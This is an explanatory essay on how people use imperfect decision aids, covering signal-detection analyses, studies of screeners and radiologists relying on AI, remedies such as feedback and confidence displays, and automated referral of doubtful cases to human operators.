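Using a poor aid almost perfectly achieves little, as the next table shows. The table gives the accuracy of someone with a d′ of 2 who uses each aid in four ways, assuming that both events are equally common and errors are independent.

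| Aid's reliability | Ignores the aid | Moves the cutoff half the optimal distance | Makes the best use of it | Always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 60.0% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

With the 60% aid, ignoring it altogether loses only half a percentage point. A person who never read any aid's answers would therefore look like an expert user of the worst one and lose 12.5 points with the best. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, makes the same point about this experiment, explaining that people approached the optimum only because the best strategy with a useless aid is to ignore it. (She describes the useless aid as one whose reliability approaches zero. With two possible answers it is really one whose reliability approaches 50%, since an operator could do very well by reversing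 the answers of an aid that was always wrong.)

The table also shows that the same habit can look skilful or careless, depending on the aid. Operators who move the cutoff half the optimal distance are over four percentage points more accurate than the 85% aid, but over one point less accurate than the 96% aid.

*Leaving money on the table* (2026) extended this work by varying the difficulty of the task as well as the aid's reliability. The 127 participants performed a signal detection task with and without an aid. They always fell short of the optimal shifting cutoff, a less strict benchmark than optimal weighting. The shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. The paper describes the resulting losses of accuracy as substantial.

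Its explanation is that people don't increase their dependence on the aid enough when the aid improves or the task gets harder. For example, with an aid that is right 93% of the time, someone with a d′ of 2 should move their cutoff 1.3 standard deviations. If a harder task lowers their d′ to 1, so that they are right only 69% of the time alone, they should move it 2.6 standard deviations, because their own evidence is worth less. If they move it 0.6 in both tasks, roughly the distance seen in 2017, they are right 92.5% of the time in the easier task, 2.2 points below the best use of the aid, and 83.6% of the time in the harder one, 9.4 points below. Copying the aid would make them right 93% of the time in both tasks.

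*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found in one experiment that automation improved people's efficiency more in difficult tasks. The improvement was less clear in a second experiment, which mixed aids of different reliability at random. These findings seem to contradict the result above, but both can be true of the same person because the study compared people's performance with their own unaided performance, not with the best they could have achieved. In the example above, the aid adds 8.4 points in the easier task and 14.5 in the harder one, even though the person wastes far more of its value in the harder one.

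Airports may be moving towards the combination in which operators lose the most accuracy. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger explain in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that several countries have introduced automated explosives detection so that passengers can leave electronic devices in their cabin bags. Leaving them in speeds up the checkpoint but makes the X-ray images harder to judge.

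### Students and professionals

Much of this evidence comes from young adults in short sessions with nothing at stake, and they would probably do better with more practice. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 people detected threats with an aid while also doing a tracking task. Over the four quarters of the experiment, they came to depend more on both the aid's alarms and its silence, and their scores rose. A single session may therefore exaggerate how much people lose. But the improvement doesn't show how close to the optimum they would eventually get, and operators in many jobs rarely find out which answers were right.

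Professionals also differ from students in ways that practice with the aid wouldn't remove. CASRA (2021), a Swiss research centre for airport security, notes that operators who perform well unaided are more self-confident and rely more on their own judgement, while those who perform poorly benefit more from a reliable aid. Greater confidence could make experts neglect an aid that outperforms them, but experts are more often right when they overrule an aid.

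*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified airport screeners with novices. Some people in each group worked with an aid. Average sensitivity was 2.31 for the screeners and 1.32 for the novices. Novices with the aid did significantly better than those without it, but screeners with the aid did not do detectably better than other screeners.

The screeners had less to gain from the aid than the novices, so their smaller benefit doesn't show that they wasted it. If the aid is 85% accurate, its errors are independent of the person's, and the events are equally common, perfect use would add about 12 percentage points to the accuracy of someone with the novices' sensitivity but only about 5 points for someone with the screeners'. The difference in benefit between the two groups also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance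 (p = 0.06).

Other professionals do seem to give aids too little weight, like the screeners mentioned earlier, who dismissed many true alarms in the study by Hügli and colleagues. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment in which radiologists received an AI's advice as a probability, such as the chance that a patient had pneumonia. The radiologists shifted their own estimates towards the AI's but did not benefit from its help. The experimenters attributed this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and neglecting the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

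The radiologists were right to give their own first impressions some weight, even though the AI was often more accurate, but they gave them too much. Ignoring the overlap between their evidence and the AI's is harder to correct than the students' failure to shift their cutoffs far enough, because a radiologist could trust the AI exactly as much as its accuracy deserves and still count the shared evidence twice. The dot experiments couldn't reveal this error because their aid shared no evidence with the participants.

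Hospital records show what radiologists do at work, though they are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, over twelve years in a large hospital system. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it marked negative but only 84% of those it marked positive. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year, so they apparently accepted more of them later. Radiologists also differed a good deal. Women, for example, were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override a positive finding.

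Even a radiologist who was never wrong would agree with the AI's negative findings more often than its positive ones, so the gap between 97% and 84% does not by itself show that radiologists wrongly rejected the AI's alarms. Suppose one scan in ten contains a clot, and the AI catches 90% of clots and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other scans. A perfect radiologist would then agree with 99% of its negative findings and only 67% of its positive ones, so accepting 84% of the positive findings would be too many. If the AI were more accurate or clots were more common, 84% could be too few. Researchers would need to establish independently which of the disputed scans showed a clot to know whether radiologists accepted too many positive findings or too few.

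## What brings operators closer to the rational standard

A remedy can make people follow an aid more often without making them use it better. Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time, the aid's errors are independent of the operator's, and the operator can't tell in which disagreements the aid is right. A campaign then persuades the operator to follow the aid in 70% of disagreements instead of 30%. The table shows how often the operator's final answers are right.

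| Share of disagreements in which the operator follows the aid | 90% aid | 75% aid | 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| 70% | 85.5% | 75.0% | 64.5% |

The campaign adds six points with the best aid by reducing disuse, and loses six with the worst by increasing misuse. Researchers who tested it only with the 90% aid would report a success. A remedy improves reliance only if it makes people follow good aids more and bad ones less, or helps them recognize when an aid is right.

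Which remedies might work depends on why people choose badly. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce described three errors, and the two harder to correct are misjudging an option and knowingly taking the worse one.

### Feedback on errors

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* that operators are more likely to accept advice they judge to be reliable. Telling operators how often an aid is wrong should therefore change how they use it, if they had misjudged its error rate.

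Operators need figures on their own errors as well as the aid's. Students in the camouflaged-soldier experiments expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides. Hearing that a detector that was right on 90% of slides had made 20 errors would, if anything, have lowered their opinion of it. A student who was right on 75% of slides would have learned more from hearing that they had made 50 errors themselves.

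Feedback from only a few cases can mislead. This student has about a one in seven chance of doing at least as well as the 90% detector over 20 slides, but almost no chance over 200.

Dzindolet and colleagues cite research from 1995 in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness made people less likely to ignore it after false alarms. They also suggest that feedback after every trial might be more effective than a reliability figure given once at the start.

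Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, examined how people adapt when they get feedback after every trial. In one experiment, 125 people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. They were in five groups of 25, whose aids differed in how often their alarms and their silences were correct. Participants could go along with the aid, go against it, or check the images first. They adjusted to the alarms and the silences separately, and their behaviour moved towards a theoretical optimum that Schuler had worked out, though he notes that this optimum still needs testing.

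These participants were not simply learning to follow the aid more. In a later experiment by Schuler, participants who knew in advance how likely the aid was to be right adjusted slightly faster than those who didn't. Participants also gave up some accuracy at detecting threats to attend more to tracking, which can be rational when both tasks count.

It is a little surprising that feedback worked this well, because the people who sorted orange and blue dots also learned after each answer whether they were right, yet still used their aid badly. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Schuler's participants were largely learning when to look at the images, which people can learn from a few wasted or missed checks. People sorting dots had to learn how strong their own impression must be before they overruled the aid. They could learn very little about that from each error, since even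 someone with the best possible cutoff makes errors.

Totals also can't show in which cases to follow an aid. They can reduce reliance loss, but discrimination loss remains unless people learn which kinds of case the aid gets wrong, as in the example with blurred and clear images.

### Training people to act on what they know

In 2007, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tested scenario training as a remedy for intent errors, which feedback can't correct. Of the participants who received feedback without scenario training, 55% still did not rely on the aid, compared with 29% of those who received both.

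The training therefore removed nearly half of the refusals that remained after feedback. This suggests that many of those refusals came from participants who knew the aid was the better choice, but the percentages alone aren't enough to establish this. Training might also have made the feedback more believable or led participants to think the experimenters wanted them to choose the aid.

Correcting an intent error without also correcting misjudgement can do harm. Suppose a student is right on 75% of slides and has a detector that is right on 60%, but believes the detector is right on 93%. The student still uses their own answers because they want to earn their reward themselves. The two mistakes cancel, so the student makes the better choice. If training removes only the reluctance to use the detector, the student switches to it and their accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. Scenario training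 is therefore safer when people also get accurate feedback.

### Displaying how sure the aid is

People may give an aid's answer the wrong weight because they can't interpret what it displays, such as the raw ratings in the 2017 dot experiments. An operator who sees odds or a percentage doesn't have to learn what a rating means.

*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested whether a clearer format would help people use an aid. In three experiments, people did the same dot task alone or with an aid that was 93% reliable. In the first two, the aid showed its answer with a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it expressed its confidence in words, with or without a visual display.

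People did about equally well with every format, and no better than some of the least efficient strategies for combining two judgements. Bartlett and McCarley concluded that changing the format is unlikely to make people dramatically more efficient. The raw ratings were probably not the main obstacle in 2017, since people who could read the odds directly did no better.

Graded information has helped more in other experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites two studies from 2014 in which people did better with alarms that had a middle level, such as "potentially too high", than with alarms that only distinguished "ok" from "too high". It also describes a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots' decisions about ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw how confident the aid was in each case were less prone to automation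 bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

A confidence label can help or harm. Suppose an aid that advises on a choice between two options is right 75% of the time overall. Half its advice is labeled "high" and is right 90% of the time, and the other half is labeled "low" and is right 60% of the time. An operator who is right 70% of the time should follow the "high" advice and rely on their own judgment for the rest, which raises their accuracy to 80%. An operator who is right only 55% of the time should follow both kinds, so the label doesn't help them decide when to follow the aid. An operator who follows the "high" advice but always does the opposite of the "low" advice will be right 65% of the time, which is worse than following all of the aid's advice.

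Tatasciore and colleagues tested labels of this kind with 131 students, who could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. In each of 200 missions, students chose between two plans for sending out an uninhabited vehicle, and an aid that was right 75% of the time recommended one. For 67 of the students, the aid also labeled its confidence as "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, although students did notice them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students relied on it less, which is sensible in principle. They rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and took longer to decide.

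### Showing the aid's reasoning

The same experiment tested whether students did better when they could see more of the aid's reasoning. In one block of 100 missions, the aid showed how much weight it had given to the vehicles' capabilities. In the other block, it also showed which environmental factors it had taken into account and their predicted effects on each plan.

When students saw the fuller reasoning, they used the aid more accurately, decided faster, and reported a lower workload and more trust in the aid. An operator who sees the aid's reasons may notice a specific error, such as misjudging the effect of fog, while a confidence label shows only that the aid may be wrong.

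The evidence on showing people the aid's reasoning is mixed. In two earlier experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues review, fuller reasoning from the aid made people better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the aid. Most of the benefit came from accepting right advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, fuller reasoning made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, and they rejected less of the wrong advice. Some people may agree because an explanation is detailed, without reading it closely enough to check it.

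Whether more agreement helps depends on the aid's accuracy. When an aid is right 75% of the time, right advice is three times as common as wrong advice. If all errors are equally bad, a rise of six percentage points in people's acceptance of right advice is then worthwhile unless their acceptance of wrong advice rises by more than 18 points. With an aid that is right half the time, the limit is six points. An explanation that helped with the first aid could therefore do harm with the second, even if people responded to it in the same way.

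### Practising a better strategy

People may keep using an aid badly because they have never tried anything else. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, observe that operators like to choose when to use an aid but seldom choose appropriately and usually gather too little evidence before deciding. Their experiment had people try the alternative first.

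Participants gathered evidence about the movement patterns of ships, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid. Later, they could decide how much evidence to gather and when to use the aid.

Once participants were free to choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they still did better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that a short period of good practice can improve later decisions, which would suit workplaces where operators want to keep their freedom to choose.

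The improvement over unaided trials is weak evidence that the training worked, because the aid could improve performance even in people who had never trained with it. A stronger test would compare trained and untrained people who were equally free to use the same aid. There is still good reason to expect required use to help, because it gives operators experience with an aid they might otherwise avoid.

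Some of the retreat after training may also have been sensible, because each further piece of evidence usually adds less than the one before. Suppose one look at a ship gives a d′ of 1 and looks are independent. The operator is then right 69% of the time after one look, 84% after four, 93% after nine and 98% after sixteen. The last seven looks add less than five percentage points, so an operator with other ships to watch may be right to skip them.

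What people learn from practice also depends on how the aid performs during it. An aid that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in a session of 20 cases, and people who practise in a session without mistakes never see why checking matters. Trainers can plant errors, but they should also tell people how common errors are in normal use, or the practice may teach them to check too often. Requiring people to practise with an aid that performs worse than they do would train them in misuse.

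### Answering before or after seeing the aid's answer

An ideal decision maker would reach the same conclusion whether they saw the aid's answer before or after examining the evidence themselves, since the information is the same either way. People may look less carefully if they see the aid's answer first. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 study of pilots planning a route. Many of those who received a poor plan from an aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

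Receiving an answer can also affect later decisions. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment in which chess players, 36 of whom held master titles, were sometimes shown the best move at critical moments. This helped them choose the right move at the time, but they played worse afterwards, a loss that would be missed if the aid were judged only by the moves it supplied.

Operators who are asked to answer before seeing the aid's output form an opinion the aid hasn't influenced. But they must examine every case, including those in which checking the aid isn't worth the effort, and they may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. Neither Dzindolet and colleagues' comparison of the two orders nor Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest predictions shows which order is better.

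The better order therefore probably depends on the task. If the operator and the aid are about equally good and make different mistakes, the operator's independent opinion is worth protecting. If the aid is much better and examining a case takes a long time, answering first mostly wastes effort.

Answering first also lets a computer combine the two judgements. For example, a program could apply the rule described earlier, keeping the aid's answer when its score is far from its cutoff and using the weld inspector's when the score is close. The pair would then reach 95.4% without the inspector having to weigh the aid's answer.

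### Letting the automation choose which cases people see

That program uses the inspector's answer for only about 16% of welds, so the inspector doesn't need to judge the other 84%. The automation can decide the clear cases itself and refer the doubtful ones to the inspector, who judges them without seeing its answer. The inspector then cannot give that answer the wrong weight or reject it out of pride.

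Doubtful cases may also be where showing people an AI's answer does the most harm. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which people became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. They had treated its assessment as independent of their own, although both were based partly on the same information.

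Referring every doubtful case could overwhelm the person who receives them, though. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* presents a policy by Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan that takes this into account. The automation examines a batch of cases and works out the probability that each one is, say, a hostile aircraft. It then calculates a referral index for each case:

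referral index = expected loss if the automation decides − expected loss if a person decides

The person's expected loss depends on their hit and false alarm rates, which get worse as the person receives more cases. For each possible number of referrals, the automation recalculates every case's index using the rates for that workload, picks that many cases with the highest indices, and adds those indices. It then chooses the number of referrals with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this method minimises the expected loss for the batch if their assumptions hold.

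The researchers tested the policy on a simulated radar screen. People had two minutes per round to classify objects as hostile or not by following a decision tree. Someone who followed it correctly would catch 87% of hostile objects and raise false alarms on 4.6% of the others. The automation used a simpler tree that caught 81% of hostile objects and raised false alarms on 18% of the others. The researchers set the loss from a miss at 12 and from a false alarm at 8.

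Their simple model of a busy operator shows how the index works. The operator takes 12 seconds per object and so can finish ten in a round, and the computer labels any others at random. With 15 objects, the hit rate falls to about 75% and the false alarm rate rises to about 20%, both worse than the automation's.

| Automation's probability that the object is hostile | Loss if the automation decides | Loss if a person with up to 10 objects decides | Loss if a person with 15 objects decides |
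|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.16 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.32 | 2.75 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.50 | 2.97 |

The case for referral is strongest at 40%, where the automation's two possible answers have the same expected loss. If a batch has ten such objects and the automation refers them all, the expected loss falls by about 40. If it also refers five objects with a probability of 80%, the operator is overloaded and the total reduction is only 21, even though a person with few objects to judge would do slightly better than the automation on each of those five.

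Part of that damage comes from labelling unfinished objects at random, which the researchers did for convenience. A real system could use the automation's answers for those objects instead, so overloading the operator would do less harm.

Kaza and colleagues estimated people's hit and false alarm rates at four workloads, using 18 participants, and then used these rates to test the referral policy on 14 others. Each participant worked through 12 batches of 30 objects under two policies, the referral policy and one that referred seven objects per batch at random. Participants had a similar amount of work under both, but losses were significantly smaller under the referral policy. In 25 simulated settings, the referral policy reduced losses by at least 15% compared with random referral.

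The experiment shows that choosing carefully which cases to refer helps. It doesn't show that referral is better than letting people see the aid's answers, because participants saw no answers under either policy. In the weld example, an inspector who combined the aid's score perfectly with their own impression would be right on 96.3% of welds, compared with 95.4% under referral. Few people would achieve those extra 0.9 percentage points, and referral cuts the number of images to examine by about five sixths.

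### What the designer has to estimate

Under a referral policy, the designer, rather than the operator, has to compare the aid's expected losses with the operator's. The designer needs to know the base rate, the loss from each kind of error, the effort each referral takes, and how accurate people are at each workload. The automation's probabilities must also be right. If it reports a 2% chance that an object is hostile when such objects are hostile 20% of the time, it will keep cases that it should refer, and nobody will look at them.

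Designers have some advantages over operators. They can pool data from many people, test the system on cases with known answers, and calculate the weights instead of guessing them. But a designer's mistake affects everyone who uses the system, not just one operator's cases.

Average rates can also be wrong for a particular person. In the first radar experiment, Kaza and colleagues excluded 10 of the 28 participants for completing less than 55% of their tasks, so the estimates describe people who roughly kept up. Someone who needs 20 seconds per object can finish only six in two minutes, so a policy of sending them nine in that time will overload them.

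The policy also assumes that people are as accurate on the referred cases as on any others. They may be less accurate, since an image that is hard for the automation could also be hard for a person. At a probability of 40%, someone who guessed would have the same expected loss as the automation, so a referral that left them guessing would take up their time without reducing the expected loss.

The designer's choice of losses also matters. Participants never learned that a miss counted for 12 and a false alarm for 8, so they could not object to those values or adjust to them. In a workplace, operators may know that the losses have changed before the designer does, for example when a passenger aircraft enters a previously empty area.

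People's accuracy can also change once the system is in use, because they no longer see the easy cases and may lose skill or come to expect every case to be difficult. A designer who tests people only on the cases the system refers to them can't tell how well they would do on the rest. To keep estimates of their accuracy up to date, the system has to send people some cases it would normally decide itself, and somebody has to determine the correct answers.
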